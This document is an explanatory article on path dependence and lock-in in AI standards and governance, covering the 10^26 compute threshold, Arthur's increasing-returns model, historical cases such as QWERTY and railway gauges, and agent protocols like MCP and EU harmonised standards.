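# Lock-in and path dependence in AI standards and governance institutions

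## What path dependence and lock-in mean for AI rules

Path dependence and lock-in describe how earlier choices constrain later ones. Economists first used the terms to explain why people keep using certain keyboards and railway gauges, and political scientists later applied them to laws, courts and welfare systems. Both terms now appear in arguments about artificial intelligence because legislatures, standards committees and companies are writing the first rules for it. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, states the usual worry that infrastructure, standards and governance arrangements will be hard to reverse once governments and firms have settled them.

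American AI laws still use a threshold from an early executive order that has since been revoked. President Biden's order of October 2023 attached certain duties to AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This total, called training compute, is a rough indicator of how powerful a model will be. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) reports that this was the first compute threshold in force and that President Trump revoked the order on entering office. California, New York and Illinois all used the same figure to define the "frontier models" covered by their safety laws of 2025 and 2026, according to a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also put it in a bipartisan draft bill, which Future of Privacy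 Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high thresholds in American bills back to Biden's order.

Nothing in the technology required a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and European legislators chose a tenth of that, 10²⁵, for their own AI Act. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* reported that the people who drafted the American rules acknowledged they had an imperfect starting point. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some at the frontier of capability. A Chinese news report on the statement, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. Three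 states therefore have laws meant for the most powerful models that use a test some of those models don't meet. Whether this makes the number "locked in" depends on which of several meanings of the term is used.

### Weak and strong path dependence

A process is path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, not only on present conditions. The social scientist Scott Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complained that the term had decayed into a fashionable way of saying that history matters, and offered formal definitions to repair it. Write x for an outcome, t for the time and h for the history so far. Then

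xₜ₊₁ = Gₜ(hₜ),

where G is whatever turns the history into the next outcome, or into a set of probabilities for it.

The weak claim, which Page calls outcome dependence, is that the past affects what happens next. This is nearly always true. The strong claim, equilibrium dependence, is that the past affects where the process ends up in the long run. The strong claim implies the weak one, but the weak one can be true without the strong one. For example, men in early Stuart England took turns in elected office, so the next holder of a seat depended on who had held it before, but over many years each eligible man served about as often as the others.

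Two of Page's urn models make the difference precise. Both start with one maroon and one brown ball. In the first, you draw a ball at random, return it, and add a ball of the opposite colour. Each draw changes the odds of the next, but the mix always drifts towards half and half. In the second, you add a ball of the same colour instead, and the mix can settle at any proportion, such as 80% maroon in one run and 63% in another. Early draws affect the final mix most. The first moves the drawn colour's share from a half to two thirds, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

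Even this second urn is not path-dependent in Page's strict sense, because only the tally of past draws matters, not their order. Three maroons followed by a brown has a probability of 1/20, as does a brown followed by three maroons, and both leave the same urn behind. Page calls this "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path". The American threshold is path-dependent in the strict sense only if the order of events mattered, so that California might have copied 10²⁵ had the European figure come first and Biden's order second. That seems plausible, since legislators often copy one another, but nobody can rerun the history to check.

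The strong claim, that an early AI rule will select among lasting outcomes, needs more proof than people who make it tend to notice. The ergodic theorem, a standard result in probability, covers any process that has a finite number of possible states, moves between them with fixed probabilities, and can eventually get from any state to any other. Such a process has the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. Anyone who makes the strong claim therefore has to identify something that breaks one of these conditions. It may have become impossible to return to an earlier state. The early choice may have changed the probabilities, for instance by creating a lobby for keeping it. Or there may be so many possible states that the process would take too long to settle for its long-run pattern to matter.

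The evidence on the 10²⁶ threshold falls short of this. A legislature can replace any figure with any other. Firms that fall below the existing threshold could well lobby to keep it, but the most prominent company to speak so far wants a lower one, and McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The record supports the weak claim, and also that early choices make similar later ones more likely. Page describes the common law similarly, saying that judges give weight to precedent, which biases later rulings towards early ones, but still overturn precedents.

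### Three meanings of lock-in

In economics, lock-in is mostly about cost. In Page's version, one choice has become better than any other because enough people have already made it. A user stays put as long as the switching cost, meaning everything the user must spend or give up to move, exceeds the gain from moving. Railways are a familiar example. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls that Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a "gauge war" between rival track widths, and that the United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War. Once neighbouring lines share a width, a company that wants to use a different one must relay its track and lose its connections. The economist Brian Arthur modelled how a small early lead can grow into such a position. Staying is the right decision if moving everybody would cost more than it gained. Lock-in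 is bad when all users would gain by moving together but each would lose by moving alone.

An arrangement can persist even when changing it would take little money or effort, because the people who want change lack the power to make it. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* describes African governments in roughly this position, since a small group of other countries is building the institutions for advanced AI without much African input. An arrangement can also persist because the people with the power to change it don't want to. The philosopher William MacAskill regards such cases as central in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay about the very long-run future. He describes rulers who keep shaping a society in a certain way indefinitely, though they could change course at any time. A definition based on whether escape is possible excludes these cases.

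A third meaning drops both cost and power and looks only at how open the future still is. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give it in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which concerns artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. In their definition, some feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if two things hold:

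- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after it, that uncertainty is much smaller, with far fewer possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability.

The three authors intend the probabilities to be the forecast of an extremely well-informed observer, rather than any particular person's guesses. This observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours and still treats things like the weather as random. They prefer this to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, in which key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change, because "impossible" raises the question of who would be making the change. They admit that their definition does not distinguish a society that rashly fixed its first guess from one that thought for a long time and remains open to argument.

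This third kind of lock-in can occur even if everything keeps changing. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligent AI arrives. Either country's system of government might then change beyond recognition, but the event would still have narrowed the range of futures. If lock-in is a reduction in uncertainty, though, it comes in degrees, and there is no sharp threshold for when uncertainty was "notable" or its fall large enough. MacAskill therefore prefers the phrase "persistent path-dependence". He asks whether an effect could easily have failed to happen, whether it will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and whether it predictably changes how good the future is likely to be.

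Those timescales run to millions of years, far too long for a reporting threshold in an Illinois statute, but the idea also applies over shorter periods. One can ask how many different thresholds a well-informed observer in early 2023 would have seriously considered possible for the United States in 2035, and how many such an observer would consider possible now. For rules and institutions, a workable definition draws on each meaning: lock-in is a state in which leaving an arrangement has become very difficult or very unlikely, even if a better one exists.

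By that definition, the 10²⁶ threshold is not locked in. Legislators can amend it easily, and a major developer is asking them to. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California's law already requires updates to definitions, and that the federal draft would have an official recommend each year, starting by January 2028, whether to change key definitions. The range of likely American thresholds has probably narrowed since 2023, though it could quickly widen again.

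### What gets locked in, and who writes standards

Biden's order was revoked but the number it set is still in use, so it helps to identify what has lasted in each case. A technical specification, such as a track width or a file format, is valuable because others follow it, and changing it means getting many users to move at once. A legal rule changes when the people who made it vote again or a court strikes it down. An organisation has staff, a budget and a mandate, and can outlast the rules it was founded to apply. It can also acquire new ones, as when Illinois legislators gave their AI law to the state's Emergency Management Agency, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) names as the administering authority. An international arrangement needs the consent of several governments to change, unless one of them withdraws. MacAskill thinks advanced AI might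 one day enforce treaties indefinitely. Some writers use "lock-in" more broadly. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's environmental risks, applies "governance lock-in" to regulators' habit of looking only at direct environmental impacts.

Technical standards need a little more explanation, because most people never see who writes them. A standard is a documented specification or procedure that many parties follow, whether a formal body set it or common use did. For AI the main sources are these:

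- ISO and IEC, two worldwide bodies that work through national members. They run a joint committee on information technology, with a subcommittee for AI.
- IEEE, an international association of engineers, which also publishes standards, several of them on the ethics of AI systems.
- CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts. At the European Commission's request they write harmonised standards, which give legal benefits to those who follow them.
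- NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, which publishes measurement methods and voluntary guidance on managing AI risk.
- Companies and open-source developers, whose software can become a standard simply because everybody builds on it. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, gives the programming libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch as examples.

Unlike a law, which a state enforces, a standard is formally voluntary, and experts agree on it in a committee without any vote by elected representatives. But Cihon describes how governments write standards into law or require them in procurement, how trade treaties spread them, and how customers insist on them, so firms around the world can end up having to follow a "voluntary" standard. International bodies have spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries in this way. Market pressure does little to promote standards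 for fundamental research, which no customer buys directly. A standard that a statute refers to is harder to replace than either document would be alone, because someone has to change both.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Lock-in makes it important to get early choices right, but *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge, explains why this is difficult. While a technology is young, people can still change its course easily, but they know too little about its effects to choose the right one. By the time they have learned, firms and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote the same year that choices soon become fixed in "material equipment, economic investment, and social habit", a passage that Leach (2026) uses in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and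 the Governance of AI* to explain why early debates deserve study.

Leach examined six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Early knowledge is already scarce, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the rules, which makes the dilemma harder.

The compute threshold largely fits Collingridge's pattern. In 2023 drafters could choose any number but had little evidence on how well training compute would track capability. By December 2026 McCandlish could say that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, but three states had already legislated. The evidence came late partly because AI companies keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons. A duty to disclose them would have given drafters that knowledge earlier without any loss of control, so knowledge and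 control don't depend on timing as rigidly as the short version of the dilemma suggests.

AI companies are now debating another early choice of measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own curve and warned of three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, this time before any statute had adopted the measure.

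Collingridge's answer was to favour decisions that are easy to correct, which legislators do not do by default. LawAI, a legal research group, told California's AI policy working group that a threshold could turn out to cover too much, too little, or both at once, and that without determined supporters a bill would probably lose its updating mechanism before it passed. The final draft of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, had almost no such mechanism. California's present law, however, does require updates.

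### Why stability is worth having

Lock-in is often the goal. People who write a right into a constitution want it to be hard to remove, and MacAskill credits the American founders with keeping liberal values alive, in modified form, for over 250 years. Obernolte and Trahan said they drafted across party lines so that their work would last.

Stable rules also let people plan. Crowell & Moring advise AI developers to build a single compliance programme for California, New York and Illinois, and to start looking now for the outside auditors that Illinois will require from 2028. Both investments make sense only if the rules are still in place after the money is spent. Cihon argues that a shared standard can build the trust between countries that a stricter agreement needs. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a framework of this sort, and governments built the Montreal Protocol on it.

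The harder problem is deciding which parts of an arrangement should be hard to change, and for whom. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a good institution might be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They add that building one might take some of the same techniques that could lock in particular values permanently. In a state AI law, the equivalent would be a firm duty on developers to report, tied to a number that officials must revisit every year.

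## How increasing returns fix a technical standard

A number in a statute is far easier to change than a keyboard layout or a railway gauge. Users stick with a common layout or gauge largely because of increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

In a network effect, users benefit from one another directly, as when a typist benefits from learning the layout that offices own. Learning requires no contact between users, since engineers improve a design as they build and operate more of it. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995) points out that competition makes firms more reluctant to move first, because a firm that switches alone bears costs that its rivals avoid.

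### Arthur's model

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, turned increasing returns into a model simple enough to work through by hand. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time as their old equipment wears out, so they cannot wait to see how the contest goes. Each buyer takes whichever technology is worth more at that moment and keeps it for good. Nobody owns either technology or promotes it by cutting prices. Half the buyers, type R, have a natural preference for A, and the other half, type S, for B. If m earlier buyers chose A and n chose B, their valuations might look like this:

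| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.5m | 5.25 + 0.5n |
| Type S | 5.25 + 0.5m | 10 + 0.5n |

An observer may know every number in this table and still not know the order in which the buyers will arrive. Arthur calls the circumstances that determine this order "historical small events". They need not be random, as long as the observer doesn't know them.

Let d = m − n be A's lead. While the lead is small, each type takes its favourite, so d rises by one whenever an R arrives and falls by one whenever an S does. To the observer this is a random walk, like a gambler's running total on a series of coin tosses. But a type S buyer will give up B once

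5.25 + 0.5m > 10 + 0.5n,

which rearranges to d > 4.75/0.5 = 9.5. In general, the barrier is the preference gap divided by the gain per adopter. Since d takes only whole values, a mathematical appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, places the barrier at the next whole number, which here is 10. From then on both types choose A, every choice widens the lead, and B never gets another buyer. By the same reasoning, type R buyers switch to B when d reaches −10. Mathematicians call these limits absorbing barriers, because the walk cannot leave once it arrives. For the losing technology, the barrier is a point of no return.

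The result depends on increasing returns. Arthur's example of diminishing returns is hydroelectric power, where suitable dam sites become scarcer as people build more dams. When returns diminish, buyers turn away from whichever technology is ahead, and in the model the market stays close to an even split. If adoption has no effect on value, the lead wanders without barriers, but it grows so much more slowly than the market that each technology's share still tends towards a half. Even when returns increase at first, A and B can share the market if engineers run out of things to learn and the payoffs level off.

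### How long the contest lasts

Random-walk theory gives both the odds and the waiting time. Put the barriers at +a and −b, and start from a tie. Each arrival is as likely to raise d as to lower it, so the average of d over many runs stays at zero. If A wins with probability p, a run ends at +a with probability p and at −b otherwise. Hence pa − (1 − p)b = 0, and

p = b/(a + b).

For the waiting time, consider d². An arrival turns it into (d + 1)² or (d − 1)² with equal chance, which raises its average by exactly one. The average number of arrivals before lock-in therefore equals the average of d² at the end:

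pa² + (1 − p)b² = ab.

With barriers at +10 and −10, A and B each win half the time, and lock-in takes 100 adoptions on average. If type R buyers preferred A by only 2.25 instead of 4.75, their barrier would move from −10 to −5. A would then win only one time in three, because type R buyers would switch to B at a smaller lead, and lock-in would take 50 adoptions on average.

The time to lock-in varies widely around these averages. In the symmetric case, the standard deviation is about 81 adoptions. About one run in ten locks in within 26 adoptions, half do so by about 76, and roughly one in ten is still undecided after 200. Even with exact knowledge of every parameter of this market, which no regulator has, nobody could reliably forecast the date of lock-in to within a factor of two.

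The current lead is only a limited guide to which standard will win and when. If A is ahead by x, its chance of winning is (b + x)/(a + b), and the expected wait until lock-in is (a − x)(b + x) adoptions. At a lead of 5, halfway to the barrier, A has a 75% chance of winning, but the expected wait has fallen only from 100 adoptions to 75. Even at a lead of 9, one buyer away from lock-in, A still has a 5% chance of losing.

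Doubling the barrier, which is the lead a technology needs for lock-in, roughly quadruples the time available before lock-in. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian, gives a version of the model in which the preference gap is 2 and each adoption adds only 0.1. A technology then has to lead by more than 20 adoptions, which takes over 400 adoptions on average.

These waits are all measured in adoptions, not years. A hundred adoptions might take railway companies decades and software developers an afternoon. The model also assumes each buyer takes one unit, but a real buyer who takes twenty could end the contest with a single order. Arthur thinks something like this happened with the car. Petrol engines gained a temporary edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol, and their production runs widened its lead.

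Lock-in also becomes harder to reverse as A's lead grows past the barrier. At a lead of 10, a subsidy slightly above 0.25 would bring type S buyers back to B. At a lead of 100, a subsidy of 45 changes nobody's choice, while one of 55 sends every new buyer to B and starts to drive A out. This is why Arthur warned governments that trying to keep two such technologies, like road and rail, in balance puts policy on a "razor-edge".

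### Whether the worse technology can win

In the example so far, neither technology is better for everybody, because if A wins, type R buyers gain and type S buyers lose. Arthur used a different set of payoffs, with identical buyers, to show that a market could settle on the technology that is worse for all of them. A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 but gains 3. The first buyer takes A, which makes A still better for the next, and every later buyer does the same. Yet beyond thirty adoptions, B would have been worth more than A with the same number. Since the buyers are identical, their order makes no difference, so this is lock-in without path dependence.

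The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis thought that real markets would rarely make such a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they asked what each person in the example knows. If buyers can see the whole schedule and expect more than thirty of them to join, they can all choose B from the start, at least where everyone's payoff depends on the final size of the network. If nobody can see the schedule, nobody could have acted on B's superiority. An avoidable mistake requires somebody to know that B is better and fail to profit from it, while ordinary buyers know only what the next adopter would get.

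Ownership matters because an owner of B could sell it below cost to early buyers and recover the money from later ones. If 100 buyers each keep the payoff they had on joining, their payoffs total 1,450 under A and 1,750 under B, so B's owner could afford to spend more than A's to win them. (Liebowitz and Margolis print 2,090 for B, apparently by counting an eleventh group of ten buyers.) Arthur excluded this possibility by assuming that nobody owns a technology or sets a price.

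Liebowitz and Margolis then sorted path dependence into three degrees:

- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects, but the outcome is as good as any other. Which side of the head to part one's hair on is their example.
- Second-degree: the choice was reasonable given what people knew, and later turned out to be inferior and costly to change.
- Third-degree: the outcome is inferior, and people had, or still have, a feasible way to do better that they know about and don't take.

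In their view, only third-degree path dependence shows that a market has failed, and they found no convincing case of it. They count the cost of organising a change as a real cost, so keeping an inferior standard can be efficient. A later theory paper, *QWERTY is efficient* (2016), goes further. In its model of people choosing between two networks at different times, the intrinsically worse network prevails only when that is efficient, and switching to the better one can be wasteful.

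Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, noted that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can strengthen the tendency to lock in. Buyers who expect technology A to win have a reason to buy it before it has any lead, even if a rival is better.

### Keyboards, railways and reactors

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous case, but one of the weaker ones. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop an early typewriter's type bars from jamming, a problem that soon disappeared. The economic historian Paul David attributed the layout's success to touch-typing. Schools and manuals first taught the eight-finger method on QWERTY, so offices bought QWERTY machines for the trained typists, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices used it. August Dvorak's layout, introduced in the 1930s, never became widely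 used.

Researchers dispute how much typists lose by using QWERTY. Arthur repeated a report that Dvorak's keyboard was 35% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the dramatic claims rested on dubious experiments, and cited ergonomic studies that put the advantage at 2 to 6%. According to Puffert, the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. Puffert accepts that retraining would cost more than it is worth, so QWERTY is not an example of avoidable error today. He also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how QWERTY became the standard. They suggested that makers of rival keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any maker did so when it mattered.

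Railway gauge is better evidence that small events can have lasting effects. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, to the same gauge as a mining tramway he had worked on, 4 feet 8½ inches. A rival team bidding for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. More than half the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's gauge, though Puffert reports that engineers have usually favoured a broader one. The gauge has outlasted all the original equipment because track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit what remains.

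Railways don't entirely fit Arthur's model, in which one technology takes the whole market. A railway company needs to match the lines it connects to, not the most common gauge worldwide, so different regions settled on different gauges. Puffert thinks this diversity caused much more waste than Stephenson's choice of gauge. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s and standardised quickly once long-distance traffic made it worthwhile, much as Liebowitz and Margolis would predict. Australia and Argentina each still have three. Spain's separate gauge became more of a burden as its economy joined the rest of Europe's, but Spain has kept it because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion. Few of the early builders expected their local lines to become part of an international network, so most of this diversity looks like second-degree path dependence.

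Britain's coal wagons come closest to an avoidable mistake. Small, poorly maintained wagons carried British coal until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites Scott's finding that larger, modern wagons under the railways' own control would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. They disappeared only after the government nationalised both the mines and the railways. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the wagons as a cheap way to make small deliveries, but Scott found few customers who benefited from small deliveries. It is still unknown whether reform would have been worth the political difficulty, and under Liebowitz and Margolis's test the wagons count as an avoidable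 mistake only if it would have been.

Robin Cowan's 1990 study, which Puffert summarises, argues that learning entrenched the light-water design for nuclear reactors. The design came from American submarines, and the United States hurried it into civilian use during the Cold War, when demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear power had more political value than finding the most efficient reactor. Engineers then had far more experience with light water than with any other design, which made it the sensible choice for each new plant. Cowan thought other designs might have been better with equal development. That is plausible but can't be tested, because they never received that development. Liebowitz and Margolis made the same complaint about claims for electric cars, arguing that such counterfactuals can be neither shown nor refuted.

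Their favourite case was the video recorder, which people often cite as a victory for the inferior product. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. In the summer of 1977 RCA introduced rival VHS machines, which could record for four hours against Betamax's two. VHS took the lead within months and was outselling Betamax by more than two to one by mid-1979. Technical reviewers found no consistent difference in picture quality. A two-year head start therefore did not keep the less popular product ahead. Increasing returns still played a part. Puffert cites evidence that manufacturers and distributors backed VHS because they saw others doing so.

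### What counts as a mistake

Part of the dispute is over what "lock-in" means. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that he and Arthur had never used the term as their critics did. They call a system locked in when it has entered a "trapping region" around a stable outcome and cannot leave without an outside shock. The outcome may be good, bad or no different from the alternatives.

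David also thought the third-degree category close to incoherent. It requires people to know that they would all gain from a change, even after the costs of arranging it, and still not make it. Rational people would not stay in that position for long, so examples are unsurprisingly scarce. He added that the critics relied on the economist Oliver Williamson's idea of a "remediable" outcome but left out his distinction between remedies that private parties can arrange and those that need a government. The British coal wagons show why the distinction matters.

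A more practical reply is that a different early choice might have avoided many of the costs of switching. Liebowitz and Margolis treat these costs as a good reason to stay put, which they are for anyone deciding today. In David's example, programmers spent heavily before the year 2000 on repairing software that stored dates in a form that would soon fail, although a better format would have been easy to adopt at the start. People recorded the work as productive investment, although some of it only made up for a hasty decision.

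Each side's argument applies to a different decision. Someone who wants a government to replace an established standard should have to show, as Liebowitz and Margolis demand, that the benefits exceed all the costs of switching. Someone choosing a standard for the first time faces David's problem, because the choice will create switching costs that don't exist yet. David advised governments to delay irreversible commitments rather than pick winners. He wanted them to wait longer than impatient firms would like and use the time to learn more, as long as the information gained is worth the wait.

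### Competing platforms in the laboratory

In historical cases, people can always dispute which technology was better. Laboratory experiments remove that doubt because the experimenter sets the payoffs. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan put 80 participants in groups of four, with two players of each of two types, like buyers and sellers. Each player did better on a platform with more players of the opposite type and fewer of their own. For the first five of fifteen rounds, only one platform was available, usually the inferior one. For the remaining ten, players could freely choose a platform each round.

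In sixty runs of Hossain and Morgan's experiment, subjects never settled on the inferior platform, according to the researchers' own summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). The better platform grew more slowly when it was also more expensive, but it still had 90% of the market after four rounds, according to a summary from HKUST (2010), Hossain's university. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of getting stuck existed mainly in the minds of theorists. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) reports later experiments in which markets again moved to the more efficient platform, even where the two platforms could in theory have coexisted. Players also converged on one platform when the two were identical, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)*.

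Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, replicated the original result but found that it was sensitive to a change in one payoff. They raised the reward for being on the inferior platform with both players of the opposite type and no one else of one's own type, from 13 points to 24 in one version of the game and from 11 to 22 in the other. No stable outcome includes that situation, so standard theory predicts no effect. Yet in the 13-to-24 version, where the inferior platform started with a monopoly, the superior platform's share stayed below 30% over the last ten rounds, whereas it had risen above 80% with the original payoffs. The study used 108 students. They seemed to repeat choices that had recently earned high rewards instead of working out the best joint result.

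This still does not reproduce QWERTY-style lock-in in the laboratory, because the groups with the altered payoffs were failing to settle on a platform. In the final set of games, 27% of players with those payoffs changed platform from one round to the next, against 4% with the original ones. Heggedal and Helland did find that an initial monopoly for the inferior platform made people about ten percentage points less likely to choose the better one afterwards, though this effect was less certain with the original payoffs.

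None of these games closely resembles Arthur's model or a real standard. The players knew the payoffs, met in groups of four and could move every round, paying only the access fee of the platform they chose. They had no machinery to scrap and no retraining to do. The experiments therefore support Liebowitz and Margolis's claim when people have good information and can move easily, which is when it is most likely to hold. Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin (2016), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, tested a different model in which a choice is irreversible and each player knows only their own preference. Players readily followed others onto a new platform but were more reluctant to go first than the theory predicted. That reluctance helps an established standard survive, even when its users would leave if someone else went first.

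### How converters weaken lock-in

A converter lets users of one standard get some of the benefits of another. In the early electricity industry, Thomas Edison backed direct current, while rivals built alternating-current networks. David notes that Edison had not expected anyone to invent an efficient converter between the two currents. Once engineers had one, direct-current supply facilities could reach distant users through the alternating-current network. Adapters between rival protocols for AI agents would be a modern equivalent.

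In Arthur's model, a converter can delay lock-in or prevent it. Suppose a converter gives buyers of either technology a fraction c of the benefit of the other's network. An extra adopter of A then adds 0.5 to the value of A and 0.5c to the value of B, so A's relative gain is 0.5(1 − c), and the barrier moves out from 9.5 to 9.5/(1 − c). If the converter passes on half the benefit, the barrier is 19, so a technology must lead by 20 to lock the market in, and the average wait for lock-in rises from 100 adoptions to 400. With a perfect converter there is no barrier, and each buyer can take the technology they prefer.

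A converter can reopen a locked-in market if it arrives early enough. When A leads by 12, a converter that passes on a little over a fifth of the benefit can bring type S buyers back to B, but when A leads by 100, it has to pass on more than 90%. A crude converter may therefore help competition more early on than an excellent one does later.

Adapters can undo lock-in caused by network effects, but not lock-in caused by learning. An adapter lets a user of one video or electrical system use the other, but it does not improve a reactor design that engineers have neglected for fifty years.

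Firms also decide whether to make their products compatible. Chen (2017) modelled this choice in *Switching Costs and Network Compatibility* and found that high switching costs can favour compatibility. Firms whose customers cannot easily leave would rather profit from them than compete for the whole market, and compatible networks keep competition mild. A policy that only lowers switching costs tends to lead firms to make their networks incompatible and compete for dominance. Chen finds that such a policy improves efficiency slightly at best.

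## How AI standards become costly to leave

A firm that adopts an AI standard usually commits in stages, whereas each buyer in Arthur's model commits once, by choosing a technology. The firm's programmers build on the standard, regulators and courts give it legal weight, and customers and auditors come to expect it. Each stage makes leaving more expensive because the firm would have to replace whatever that stage added.

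Roberts and Ziosi note in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that companies readily adopt standards for connecting products because products that work together reach more customers. Companies usually adopt standards that protect other people from harm only when regulators or paying customers demand it or their reputation is at stake. Network effects alone can therefore entrench a protocol, but a risk-management standard mostly depends on the law to become entrenched.

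### Agent protocols and chip software

AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using other software, have created demand for connection standards. Roberts and Ziosi had earlier seen little such demand in AI, because one company's model seldom has to work with another's. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a shared format for connecting AI applications to other software. The owner of a calendar or a database runs a small program called an MCP server, and any AI application that supports the protocol can then use it. A shared protocol reduces what is needed to connect ten applications to a hundred tools from as many as 1,000 connectors to 110 pieces of software, one for each application and each tool.

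The Model Context Protocol was adopted quickly. After a year, the project's own announcement, Model Context Protocol (2025), reported over 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits and 10,000 active servers, and listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that supported it. Downloads overstate use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. By September 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Model Context Protocol* page listed 3,688 contributing organisations. That total probably includes work on older code, since the page dates the first contribution to July 2019, five years before the protocol existed.

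Anthropic no longer controls MCP. Its *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) announced the protocol's transfer to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which looks after much of the world's open-source software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Competitors that might have avoided a protocol owned by Anthropic now have less reason to avoid MCP, which makes it more likely to become permanent. In January 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation launched MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool show an interactive display inside a chat. OpenAI had its own kit for this, and the foundation says neutral governance led OpenAI and Anthropic to build a single version together.

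MCP's best-known rival, Agent2Agent, overlaps with it only in part, and developers can use both. Google released Agent2Agent in April 2025 so that agents from different makers could pass tasks to each other, and later gave it to the Linux Foundation too. Converters are fairly easy to write, because an MCP server is often a thin layer over an interface that the tool's owner already runs, and the owner can add a second layer for another protocol. In terms of Arthur's model, a converter passes on nearly all of the network's benefit for simple requests. It passes on less for features such as MCP Apps that other protocols may lack, and for the permissions and security checks that a company has set up around its servers. MCP has a large lead, but so far it looks easy to leave. That could change as developers add extensions.

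Chip software is a harder case, because much of its advantage comes from learning. Nvidia introduced CUDA, the system for programming its chips, in the mid-2000s, and by early 2025 it counted nearly six million developers using CUDA and its other tools. Engineers have spent almost two decades tuning CUDA's libraries to Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia alone decides how CUDA develops, and its licence restricts some ways of translating CUDA programs for other chips.

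AMD, a competitor of Nvidia, offers a language very similar to Nvidia's CUDA and tools that translate CUDA code into it. Most AI researchers write in PyTorch, which runs on several makers' chips, and never use CUDA directly. But a translated program lacks the years of tuning behind the original, so somebody has to repeat that work. Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, which shows that a very large company can afford this work. A small laboratory may find it cheaper to keep paying Nvidia. AI coding agents should lower the cost for both, since they can increasingly port and tune code.

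### How a European standard gets legal force

The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight. It gives few numbers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by a campaign group, complains that legislators left such details to standards organisations, a method the EU has used for product safety since the 1980s. A harmonised standard goes through these steps:

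1. The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request that lists the standards it needs. It first did so for AI in 2023, before the Act was final, and later revised the request.
2. Their joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, writes a draft. Its experts come mainly through national standards bodies.
3. The national bodies comment on the draft and vote on it, a stage called the Enquiry. Normally a second ballot follows, the Formal Vote.
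4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. Each national body then has to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it.
5. The Commission checks whether the text accurately reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

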